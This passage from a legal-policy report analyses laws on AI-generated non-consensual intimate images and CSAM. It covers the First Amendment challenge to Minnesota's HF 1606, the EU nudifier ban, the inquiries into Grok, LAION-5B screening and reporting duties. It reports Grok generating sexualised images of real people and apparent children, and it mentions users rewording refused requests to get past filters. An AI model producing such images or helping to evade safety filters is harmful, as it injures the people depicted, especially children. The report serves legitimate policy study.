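A computer-generated picture is protected speech unless an exception such as obscenity applies. Someone who asks Grok for a satirical picture of a politician is expressing an opinion, much as a cartoonist does. It is less clear whether Grok's developer has its own free speech right in that picture. In *Garcia*, the Florida case about a chatbot, the judge was not prepared, at an early stage of the case, to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

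The Minnesota Attorney General's main argument is that HF 1606 regulates what a product can do, not what anyone says with it. The Attorney General compares nudification software to lock picks for breaking into a bookshop, and argues that selling the picks is not speech even though the burglar may want to read the books. The state also argues that xAI can't assert its users' rights, because it forbids them to make nudified images and its interests are therefore opposed to theirs.

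The comparison is imperfect because a lock pick gives access to existing books, while an image generator makes new pictures. The Eighth Circuit has held that the First Amendment protects the making of pictures. In *Ness v. City of Bloomington* (2021), a woman wanted to film a public park to document what she considered its overuse by a mosque and school. A city ordinance banned filming children there without a parent's consent, and the court held that the city could not apply it to her.

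If the First Amendment protects making a picture, a law can restrict speech by banning the equipment used to make it, even though the equipment isn't speech. A state could hardly avoid the First Amendment by banning cameras that can photograph politicians. HF 1606 targets software because of the pictures people make with it, so a court should probably review it as a restriction on speech. It is more doubtful that xAI can rely on its users' interests, but it can argue that the risk of penalties would force it to block lawful pictures too.

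### The test the law must pass

Courts review such a law more strictly if it restricts speech because of its content. The state must then show that the law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. Otherwise, the law need only serve a substantial aim without burdening much more speech than necessary.

Minnesota argues that HF 1606 is content-neutral because a skilled person may lawfully make the same picture in Photoshop. But deciding whether software has broken the law requires looking at what the picture shows. The Eighth Circuit treated the ordinance in *Ness* as content-based for this reason, so the stricter test seems more likely to apply. xAI accepts that preventing non-consensual nude images is a legitimate aim, so the dispute is mostly about how well the law fits that aim.

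xAI says that the law covers far too much. Its examples include pictures of politicians in a reflecting pool or a boxing ring, a politician as a shirtless strongman, and images made with the subject's consent. The law also has no exception for journalism, art or medicine. The state replies that a consenting adult can simply take a nude photograph, and that parody is exempt because the result must be realistic enough to be believed.

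The reply about parody is only partly convincing. The test in HF 1606 is whether a reasonable person would believe that the intimate part belongs to the person shown, not whether they would believe that the scene happened. A viewer might know that a senator never boxed and still believe that the bare chest in the image is his.

The state has a stronger argument on evidence. To have a whole law struck down, a challenger must show that its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its lawful ones. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court required lower courts to examine a law's full range of applications before striking it down. xAI has offered a few examples of lawful pictures but no figures for how common they are, though it gives figures for illegal use. Even if xAI fails to overturn the whole law, it might win a ruling that protects particular kinds of picture.

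The company also points to narrower laws, including Minnesota's deepfake statute and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which punish people who share such images. Minnesota answers that these laws apply only once someone has been harmed, and that more than half of victims don't know who made the images. It compares relying on them to setting out buckets instead of fixing a leak. This is a good argument where a man makes nude pictures of a child and keeps them, because nobody else may ever find out and only the company is in a position to stop him.

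In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a ban on sharing private sexual images without consent passed the strict test. The court upheld the ban because it was narrow, although the state cites the case as showing that these images have no constitutional protection. Prosecutors had to prove that the defendant shared the image intentionally and knew, or should have known, that the person had not consented. The ban also had exceptions for purposes such as news and medicine. HF 1606 has none of these limits, which helps explain why Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) calls the law very badly drafted.

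### Why speech laws usually require knowledge

xAI's last objection is that HF 1606 imposes strict liability. Outside speech law this is common, for instance in claims over defective products. The Supreme Court has been much less willing to accept strict liability where it might make people afraid to speak.

The leading case is *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a shop, whether or not the bookseller knew what was in it. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction of Eleazar Smith, a bookshop owner, although obscene books have no constitutional protection. It reasoned that a bookseller who could go to jail for an unread book would sell only the books he had time to inspect, so the public would lose access to many lawful ones.

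The Eighth Circuit applied this reasoning in *Video Software Dealers Association v. Webster* (1992). Missouri had banned shops from renting or selling certain violent videos to minors. The court struck down the law, partly because a shop could break it without knowing what was on the tape. It read *Smith* to require a knowledge element in any law that deters protected speech. The decision binds Judge Frank, and the three appeals judges hearing xAI's case would normally have to follow it too.

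*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) applied similar reasoning to a person's own words. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and some of them frightened her badly. A jury convicted him without having to find that he understood how threatening the messages were. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect true threats, but that prosecutors must prove recklessness, which here meant that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that she would take his messages as threats of violence. Otherwise, people might avoid lawful speech for fear that others would misread it.

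HF 1606 provides only for civil penalties and damages, while *Smith* and *Counterman* were criminal cases. Minnesota could point to this distinction, but it has limited force. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a libel case, the Supreme Court barred states from awarding damages for false statements without some proof of fault. A $500,000 penalty may also deter a company more than a short jail term deters a bookseller.

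### A company whose machine makes the picture

There is a reason to treat xAI more harshly than a bookseller, because its model generates the picture, while a bookseller sells what other people wrote. One precedent is the rule that someone who films a child in a sexual act can be guilty without knowing the child's age, which the Eighth Circuit applied in *United States v. Pliego* (2009). An AI company doesn't meet the child, as the person filming does, but it can check every request and every result.

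The precedent does not go as far as HF 1606, however. The person filming knows that he is filming sex, and the law removes only the need to prove that he knew the child's age. Under HF 1606, a company can be liable without knowing that the image exists.

Companies can also check pictures automatically, which weakens the comparison with Smith, who could not have read every book in his shop. But automatic filters make mistakes, and a company that wants to miss fewer illegal pictures has to block more lawful ones. The size of the penalty gives it a strong reason to do so. If it earned five cents a picture, one maximum penalty would equal its revenue from ten million pictures. It might reasonably decide to stop editing photographs of people. xAI can cite the change to Grok in Minnesota as evidence of this effect, but the state can argue that the change shows xAI could switch off the offending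 feature without losing the rest.

The state's direct answer on knowledge is that xAI cannot deliberately ignore how people use Grok. The company has counted its suspended accounts and its reports to NCMEC, so it knows that people use Grok for this purpose and has failed to stop them. This argument would be strong under a law against recklessness, but it is a weaker defence of HF 1606, under which a start-up that had never received a complaint would be just as liable for its first prohibited image.

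Judge Seeborg's ruling against Meta in *Bouck* suggests that courts might eventually treat a company as knowing what its software detects. That would make a knowledge requirement much easier to satisfy, at least for pictures that a filter had flagged. But HF 1606 also applies to pictures that every filter missed. Under *Webster*, the law's greatest weakness is that it doesn't require any knowledge, unless the Eighth Circuit decides that it regulates a product and not speech.

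### If the law covered only CSAM

If Minnesota replaced HF 1606 with a law covering only sexually explicit images of identifiable children, the objections involving politicians, consenting adults and swimming trunks would no longer apply. Federal appeals courts have upheld bans on such images, and in *Anderson* the Eighth Circuit did so under strict scrutiny. Protecting children is a compelling interest, and consent and artistic value are weak counterarguments.

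Strict liability would still be a problem, because the books that Los Angeles banned in *Smith* had no constitutional protection either. In *Ferber*, the Supreme Court said that criminal liability for child pornography requires some proof of the defendant's mental state. This requirement protects the lawful pictures that a company afraid of liability would refuse to make along with the illegal ones.

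A civil law limited to CSAM, however, would lead companies to refuse fewer lawful images. A company afraid of making CSAM would probably refuse sexual pictures of young-looking adults, and perhaps sexual pictures of any real person, but it would have little reason to refuse a picture of a politician in a boxing ring. A court might therefore accept a weaker mental-state requirement in such a law, such as proof that the company was careless. No Supreme Court decision settles whether a state could require no fault at all. A legislature that wanted to avoid the risk of its law being struck down could require recklessness, which would cover a company that knew its filters often failed and left them unchanged.

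### Laws that depend on knowledge

California has taken a safer course. AB 621, in force since January 2026, lets victims sue people who knowingly facilitate or recklessly aid the making or sharing of sexual deepfakes. It also presumes that businesses that keep nudification sites running, such as web hosts and payment processors, are liable if they continue for more than 30 days after receiving sufficient evidence that they are serving such a site. Texas requires still more proof under its "sole intent" test.

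Operators of dedicated nudification sites could be liable in both Minnesota and California because they know what their product does. The laws differ most for a general chatbot whose filters occasionally fail. A Minnesota victim would only have to show that the chatbot made the picture, while a California victim would need evidence of what the company knew or disregarded, most of which is in the company's records.

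AB 621 should be easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge, since a company that neither knows nor suspects it is helping to make such images has little reason to block lawful ones. But requiring knowledge can give a company a reason not to look closely at what its model produces. Including recklessness reduces that incentive, provided victims can show that the company understood the risk.

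## Duties to prevent generation: Europe, Britain, Australia and the United States

Regulators in Europe, Britain and Australia can reduce a company's incentive to remain ignorant by enforcing duties to take precautions. A provider can break such a duty by failing to test or filter its model, even if no victim sues and nobody traces an image to a user. The regulator can demand internal records that a private claimant might spend years trying to get. But any fine goes to the state, so a victim who wants compensation usually still has to bring her own claim.

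Legislators wrote most of these duties for websites that host users' posts, and have extended them unevenly to software that generates images.

### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few AI practices outright, such as some kinds of social scoring. The original bans did not cover sexual images, and neither did the amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, traces the addition of such a ban to March 2026, when the Council included a ban on "nudifier apps" and AI-generated CSAM in its negotiating position and the Parliament adopted a similar ban on non-consensual intimate content.

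The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains the final wording, which has applied since 2 December 2026. It prohibits placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it if the system generates or manipulates:

- realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent; or
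- CSAM, as the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse defines it.

The directive's definition includes realistic images of children who do not exist, so the CSAM ban covers wholly synthetic images as well as morphed ones.

Read alone, these words would outlaw almost every capable image model. A further paragraph therefore limits the ban on providers to two situations. In one, the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose. In the other, the provider meant no harm but all of the following are true:

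- The system's design, training or features make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- A user can get that outcome without significant technical modification.
- The provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

The word "reproducible" should exclude a result that nobody can repeat. The condition about technical modification helps a developer if an offender has retrained the model, but not if ordinary users can easily get around its filters.

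The European Union's preamble gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and acting on reports of abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider that keeps control of its system, for instance by offering it through a website, may also have to track and report misuse. What a provider must do to correct a failure depends partly on how it released the system, and the preamble mentions open-source releases in this context. An open-weight developer presumably doesn't have to recall copies it can't reach, but it might have to withdraw the model file or publish a safer version.

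Under the AI Act, a "deployer" is a person or organisation that uses a system in a professional or official capacity. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making prohibited material. Criminal law, rather than the AI Act, covers people who make it privately.

The ban would not have covered most of the pictures that made Grok notorious. It excludes partly nude images where the intimate parts are covered, and the CSAM definition requires sexual conduct or a depiction of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. A picture of a real girl in a bikini normally meets neither test. The far more explicit material that AI Forensics found in Grok's separate app is much closer to what the ban prohibits.

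The European Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems embedded in very large platforms. Grok is both. National authorities supervise most other systems, including the typical nudification site. According to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, people can complain to these authorities or enforce the ban directly in court, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

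The maximum fine for a large company is the higher of those two figures, but under the AI Act the maximum for small and medium-sized companies is the lower. A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000, which its owners might treat as a business expense. An order to leave the market would hurt them more, if an authority can enforce it.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification apps were still available in the EU on the day the ban began. Together, the ten had received more than six million visits from the EU in October. One day is too short to judge the ban, but operators had known the date since July. The Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to stop people finding the apps through their services. These companies have offices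 and revenue in Europe, so they are easier to pressure than an anonymous website.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models before anyone turns them into a product. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

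These duties have a limited effect on CSAM. xAI's largest language models probably exceed the computing threshold, but a specialised image model can do great harm while falling far below it. Early versions of Stable Diffusion needed less than a hundredth of the threshold. The Act also defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so CSAM may not qualify, because small models can already produce it.

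Developers can show compliance by following the code of practice, which requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The AI Office could argue that sexual images on the scale of the Grok episode pose such a risk, but it has a much simpler case under the new ban.

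### The Digital Services Act investigation of Grok

The Digital Services Act applies to Grok mainly through X. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their service every year, and again before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

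On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened formal proceedings over Grok. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features in the EU, and whether X should have sent the Commission a risk assessment before launching them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. One report classed the dissemination of CSAM as a "low risk item".

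Vergnolle, who studied the legal and technical links between X and Grok, argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. X could argue in response that Grok is a separate company's product. Vergnolle's argument is convincing for the @Grok account and the "Edit Image" button, which put pictures directly into public threads, but it is harder to extend to Grok's own app, which people can use without opening X.

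Vergnolle also goes too far in describing the case as one where the illegality of the content is least in doubt, since many of Grok's sexualised pictures of apparent children may not legally be CSAM. But the risks that a platform must assess also include harm to minors and gender-based violence, so the Commission can find that X took too few precautions without proving that each bikini picture was illegal.

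The Commission had not announced a decision by early December 2026. Its case against Meta over fraudulent advertisements suggests how long one might take. Those proceedings began in April 2024, and the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out only provisional findings, to which Meta can still reply before any final decision. The Commission criticised Meta for reporting much the same risk in four successive assessments without dealing with it properly. X could face a more basic criticism because it left Grok out of its assessments.

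### Britain and the private chatbot

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 regulates particular kinds of service, and AI is not one of them. The Act covers a generative tool mainly if it lets users share what they make with other users, as on X; if it searches more than one website or database; or if it publishes pornography, in which case it must check that visitors are adults.

The Act's strongest duties against CSAM apply to services where people share content. These services must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent users from encountering CSAM, and remove it quickly once they know about it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

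Under these categories, the duties on illegal content may not apply to a chatbot that doesn't search the web and lets users make pictures only they can see, even if it generates CSAM on request. This gap soon mattered in the Grok episode. Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026, but said the following month that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. It could only consider whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography, which protect children from seeing such pictures but not from appearing in them.

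In February the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to bring all chatbot providers under the duties on illegal content. The government sought a power to amend the Online Safety Act by regulations through the Crime and Policing Bill, which also created the offence of making a CSA image-generator. Making regulations is faster than passing a new Act each time the technology changes, but the power gives ministers wide discretion over what companies must do. It also imposes no duties on providers until ministers use it.

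The X investigation concerns whether the company assessed the risks before making a significant change to its service, took appropriate steps to keep illegal images from British users, and removed them quickly. Ofcom (2026) published an update in October, but no final decision appears to have followed. Ofcom has also been tightening its general rules, and in September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Those measures should limit the spread of such images but do not prevent models from generating them.

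In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech, a small operator that ran a nudification site, £50,000 for having no age checks. The penalty shows the older law's odd priorities, because the company was punished for letting children use the site, not for creating nude images of people. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety acknowledges that fines are also difficult to collect from overseas companies with no assets in Britain (Griffiths, 2026).

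Ofcom can ask a court to cut off a site's income or block access to it, but only while the site is still breaking the rules. An operator can therefore avoid an order by blocking British visitors when Ofcom acts, then let them back in later. Griffiths suggests allowing pre-emptive orders against such sites, and orders based on an unpaid fine alone. He also raises the possibility of letting Ofcom itself require urgent temporary measures. If Ofcom had held that power in January, it could perhaps have made X suspend image editing within days.

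### Australia's standard for generators and model libraries

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, wrote a binding industry standard that names generative AI and came into force on 22 December 2024, a year before the Grok episode. The standard covers a broad range of websites and apps and creates two categories relevant to this report.

A "high impact generative AI" service is one that people can use to generate sexually explicit or other seriously harmful material. A service falls outside this category if its controls reduce the risk of such use to an immaterial level. Otherwise, the provider must regularly review and test its models for this risk and promptly adjust them in response. It must also warn users who try to produce child abuse material about the criminal consequences, and make its outputs identifiable as AI-generated.

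A "model distribution platform", a site that hosts AI models for download, must prohibit misuse in its terms, respond to complaints and act when an uploader breaks the terms. Neither the EU's ban nor Britain's Online Safety Act deals so directly with these sites.

The maximum penalty was A$49.5 million in 2025. The Commissioner does not appear to have obtained a penalty under the standard against an image generator or a model library, but she has had some success without going to court. In September 2025 she formally warned a British company whose nudification services received about 100,000 visits a month from Australia and had featured in cases at Australian schools. The company blocked Australian users within weeks. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, changed its worldwide terms after she raised concerns about child abuse material. Uploaders must now take steps to reduce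 the risk that people will misuse their models, and Hugging Face risks a penalty if it does not enforce those terms.

The nudification company's withdrawal protects Australians only from its own sites, and only while the block lasts. Hugging Face's change applies everywhere, but its value depends on how closely the platform checks uploads.

The standard was less useful against Grok's public images. In January 2026 the Commissioner's office said the images of children it had reviewed so far did not meet the legal threshold for child sexual exploitation material.

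The Australian government has proposed a broader "digital duty of care" that would require online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. It announced the plan in November 2024 and consulted on the details a year later, but the duty does not appear to have become law. The duty could cover sexualised pictures that fall short of CSAM, depending on how Parliament defines harm. The government has separately promised to restrict access to nudification tools.

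### Removal in the United States, and proposals to go further

No US federal statute appears to require an AI company to prevent its model from generating child sexual abuse material. The closest duty is in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which since 19 May 2026 has required platforms to remove an intimate image published without the consent of the person shown within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can seek civil penalties from platforms that don't comply.

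The removal duty begins only after publication, when the image may already have spread to other services. It applies mainly to services built around user content, so it covers X but probably not a private image generator. Someone must also request removal on behalf of an identifiable person, which excludes wholly synthetic images and any image the victim doesn't know about. A company that removes nothing faces real legal risk, but the duty does not require companies to test their models.

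The most direct proposal for changing this is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let the US attorney general, state attorneys general and injured people sue developers under federal law for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. A developer could not use its terms of service to escape liability, and a foreign developer would have to appoint an agent in the United States to accept service of lawsuits.

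For the Tennessee plaintiffs, such a law would settle whether software counts as a product, and its definition of harm includes emotional distress. They would still have to prove that the design caused their injuries. Liability under the bill would depend on someone having been injured, so it is closer to ordinary product liability than to the European duties. The main exception is the power it gives to attorneys general.

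A House bill, the Deepfake Liability Act, would instead make Section 230 protection conditional on a platform taking reasonable steps against abuses such as intimate deepfakes. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat, introduced it in December 2025. It would give social networks a strong incentive to take those steps, but the incentive would be weak for a company like xAI if courts decide that Section 230 never protected its model's output. Neither bill appears to have become law, and both will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

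An American duty of care would also face First Amendment challenges, but it would be easier to defend than Minnesota's liability without fault, because a careful company could comply without shutting down its image tools.

### Privacy regulators

Regulators can also act under data protection law, because altering a photograph of a real person involves processing that person's personal data. The law applies even if the result is not CSAM or nude, so it is well suited to altered photographs that show people in swimwear. It does not cover images of children who do not exist.

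The Privacy Commissioner of Canada has made the clearest findings, holding X Corp. and xAI responsible for Grok's use of people's images, but he cannot fine them or order them to change the product. He would have to ask the Federal Court to do so. Britain's Information Commissioner and Ireland's Data Protection Commission both opened investigations in February 2026. They can impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, but neither appears to have announced a final decision. The Irish regulator leads for the whole EU because X has its European headquarters in Dublin.

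### The duties compared

| Law | Who owes the duty | What triggers it | Standard | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban | Providers of AI systems; professional users who intend to make the material | Prohibited material is the system's purpose, or a foreseeable and reproducible result | Reasonable and adequate safeguards, unless the material is the purpose | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
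| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Training compute above a threshold, or designation by the Commission | Test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Size, then annually and before critical new features | Reasonable, proportionate and effective measures | 6% of turnover |
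| UK Online Safety Act | Services for sharing content, search services and pornography sites | Type of service and links to the UK | Proportionate measures; prompt removal | £18 million or 10% of revenue |
| Australian standard | High-impact generators and model libraries | Risk of seriously harmful material, or hosting models | Test and adjust models; enforce terms | A$49.5 million (2025) |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Platforms for user content | A valid request from, or on behalf of, the person shown | Remove within 48 hours | Civil penalty for each violation |
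| AI LEAD Act (proposed) | Developers, and in some cases deployers | Harm from a defective product | Reasonable care in design and warnings | Damages and civil penalties |

### Can a company tell what it must do?

Words such as "reasonable", "adequate" and "proportionate" give engineers little guidance. The EU's ban is especially unclear because its binding text requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while its preamble accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A filter that misses one attempt in a thousand might meet the second standard but not the first. The Commission has published draft guidelines but is accepting comments on them until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban took effect.

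European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, does not support the companies' excuses over Grok, but it objects to how the ban was adopted. Its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) calls the ban rushed and criticises legislators for bypassing the AI Act's procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices. A slower process might have resolved the conflict between the text and the preamble.

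Still, a detailed list of required filters would date quickly, and companies might do only what it required. Lawmakers have long used flexible standards for dangerous products and workplaces, and regulators have filled in the detail through guidance and decisions. The uncertainty also mostly affects companies that have tried to comply. A provider that did no testing, or kept a feature running for days after learning how people were using it, will struggle to argue that the law was unclear. In borderline cases, the fairest approach is for regulators to start with corrective orders and reserve the largest fines for companies that ignore them.

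### Blocking too much

Suppose an image service receives ten million requests a day, of which 1,000 seek CSAM. A filter that stops 99% of those and wrongly blocks one in 200 lawful requests will let through ten requests for CSAM and refuse about 50,000 lawful requests. As under Minnesota's law, the company has a reason to block too much, because it usually faces no fine for refusing lawful requests, such as one involving a mother's picture of her children at the beach.

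A standard of reasonable care limits this effect, since the company does not have to do everything possible to reduce the ten to zero. The European Union also defends its ban as closely tailored, pointing out that the rule on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and allows them with consent. That is a good answer for satire and most art, but a less complete one for lawful sexual images of adults, which a cautious provider may refuse altogether.

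The removal duty in the United States creates a similar imbalance. The TAKE IT DOWN Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, but it has no procedure for the person who posted the material to object. Platforms have only 48 hours to decide, so they may find it safest to delete anything that draws a complaint. That is acceptable for sexual pictures that appear to show a child. False complaints against news reports or lawful adult images are a greater danger, which Congress could reduce by penalising people who knowingly make them.

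### The burden on small developers

Filters, testing and round-the-clock moderation cost a start-up a much larger share of its income than Google. If only large companies can afford to comply, the rules may strengthen their position and discourage people from releasing open models. The EU partly allows for this by setting lower fines for small companies and requiring only measures that are reasonable for the particular system.

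A complete exemption for small companies would be a mistake, because a nudification site can do great harm with a handful of staff. Size is a sensible criterion for the Digital Services Act, which deals with how widely material spreads, but it is a poor way to decide who may offer a tool that undresses children in images. Australia's test is more suitable because it puts a small company selling fake nudes in the high-impact category but lets one stay out if its product, such as a logo generator, has almost no chance of producing sexual images.

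## What reasonable care requires, and the legal obstacles to testing

Laws that require "reasonable" safeguards leave regulators and courts to decide what a careful AI company would have done, and an American jury must decide the same question in a negligence case. A jury can consider what other companies do, but common practice does not settle the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios at the time. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the same court offered a rough formula under which a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution was less than the probability of the injury multiplied by its severity.

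An image generator that accepts photographs of strangers can foreseeably cause serious injury, so a company will struggle to justify omitting a cheap precaution. The most informative precaution is to test whether the model can produce CSAM, but in many countries that test may itself be a crime.

### The Safety by Design principles

The nearest thing to an industry standard is the Safety by Design for Generative AI principles, which Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that works on responsible technology, published in April 2024. They cover a model's development, release and maintenance. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Thorn's first annual progress report, lists eleven companies that have committed to the principles, and xAI is not one of them. The eleven are Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI.

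The principles are voluntary, and Meta (2024) promised only to apply them "as appropriate", but they could still matter in court. A company that signed them would find it awkward to call a listed precaution unreasonable, and a victim suing a company that never signed could cite them as evidence of what was feasible.

Less is known about whether the companies have kept their promises. Thorn relied on their own accounts, which it did not audit. Some companies answered a survey, while others pointed to existing transparency reports. Thorn listed the remaining gaps only for companies that agreed to such an analysis, which can make a small, open company look worse than a large one. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, admitted that it did not yet test its models regularly for CSAM. On training data, OpenAI said only that it takes steps to remove CSAM and other harmful content and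 reduces its processing of personal data.

### Screening the training data

A developer can compare the hashes of its training images with those of known CSAM, use software to find sexual images that nobody has catalogued, and avoid websites known for illegal material. Hash matching is cheap and well established, so a developer that skips it has little excuse. Google told Thorn that it found CSAM several times in 2025 while preparing training data, and reported it to NCMEC.

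Because a model can still combine adult pornography with ordinary pictures of children, the principles also commit companies to addressing the risk of training on both. Removing the sexual images is usually more practical than removing the pictures of children, since a general image model that can't draw a family has limited uses. Mistral AI says it removes all nudity, but that would not catch every harmful picture, because a sexualised image of a child may not contain nudity.

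Metaphysic says its software for detecting sexual content is about 95% accurate, and that its tools for estimating age perform worse. If 95% means that the software misses one sexual image in 20, a collection containing a million sexual images would still have 50,000 after screening. That may be good enough for a film company that has people check every file, but a developer training on billions of images can't have people check them all.

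### The LAION-5B study

The need for screening became widely known in December 2023, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published a study of LAION-5B, a dataset compiled by the German non-profit LAION. The dataset contained links to pictures across the web and their captions, but not the pictures themselves, so developers had to download them.

Thiel could not lawfully download suspected CSAM, so he selected the entries that LAION's software had rated most likely to be unsafe and sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognises known abuse images even after small changes. He also searched for pictures that closely resembled the matches, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped verify the results. He found 3,226 entries of suspected CSAM, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

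That is fewer than one suspected entry in a million, but probably an undercount, because many links no longer worked and PhotoDNA detects only images that somebody has already catalogued. The proportion also understates the possible effect on a model, because some images appeared repeatedly. Thiel said on Douek and Stamos's podcast, Moderated Content, that repetition could make a model more likely to produce similar pictures, and that a few dozen photographs are enough to teach an existing model one person's likeness.

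LAION withdrew the dataset within days. In August 2024 it released a new version without 2,236 links that child-protection organisations had identified. It could not recall the copies that others had downloaded, and cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on the original.

### When a dataset creates liability

LAION-5B contained links to images rather than the images themselves, but Thiel concluded that anyone who had downloaded the images, even in late 2023, possessed thousands of illegal ones. Possessing such images is a federal crime only if the person does so knowingly. Pfefferkorn argued on the podcast that people who used LAION-5B with no reason to suspect what it contained should not be guilty of anything.

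Knowledge is easy to prove once an employee has confirmed that a particular file is CSAM. A software match is weaker evidence, as Amazon's false positives show. A developer that still kept an unscreened copy of the LAION-5B pictures in 2024 had good reason to think that some were illegal but did not know which. If it avoided checking for that reason, prosecutors could argue that it was deliberately ignorant under the test in *Global-Tech*.

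A developer that finds CSAM has to act quickly. Federal law gives a defence to someone who promptly destroyed the images or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them, but only if they possessed fewer than three.

It is less clear whether the trained model is also illegal. CHILD USA lists the status of real CSAM in training data among the gaps in legislation. The federal definition of a "visual depiction" includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image", so a prosecutor might apply it to a model that can reproduce a particular abuse photograph. The argument is much weaker for a model that learned only general patterns, because it stores no identifiable picture. Pfefferkorn suggested that Congress could criminalize possession of a model trained on photographs of real abuse, if prosecutors had to prove that the possessor knew about the training. The survivor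 who sued xAI in August 2026 will need similar proof about its training files.

These rules on possession discourage developers from looking for CSAM, but negligence law and the European duties give them reasons to look. Since the LAION-5B study, a developer can hardly claim that CSAM in images scraped from the web was unforeseeable.

### The duty to report

Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, online services must report apparent CSAM offences to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible after learning of them, but they need not search for them. A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it is smaller. The REPORT Act of 2024 set these amounts and extended the time companies must keep the reported material from 90 days to a year.

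The section applies to companies that offer communication, storage or computer processing to the public, so it covers a company that hosts a chatbot. It is much less likely to cover a group that only compiles datasets or publishes model weights. It also covers photorealistic images of children who do not exist, but not obscene cartoons, because its list of offences omits section 1466A.

Companies have little reason to be selective about what they report. Pfefferkorn noted that they risk a fine if they wrongly decide that a photograph is AI-generated and don't report it, but generally face no liability for reporting something lawful. Over-reporting can mislead legislators as well as burden the police. Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) cites nearly half a million AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 as evidence that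 AI-generated material was proliferating. Most of that year's AI-related reports were false matches from Amazon.

A careful company would therefore have someone review a match before reporting it, unless a child may be in immediate danger. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends human review and reports that include the user's prompt, the file and information identifying the account. It also advises combining reports about one user instead of sending one for each file. If the plaintiffs' account is right, xAI's report on Jane Doe 4's stepfather fell well short of these recommendations.

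### Filters and monitoring

The provider of a hosted model needs to check both the request and the finished picture, because an innocent-looking request can produce an illegal picture. It can also watch for users who keep rewording a refused request. OpenAI recommends slowing such users down and passing serious cases to human reviewers.

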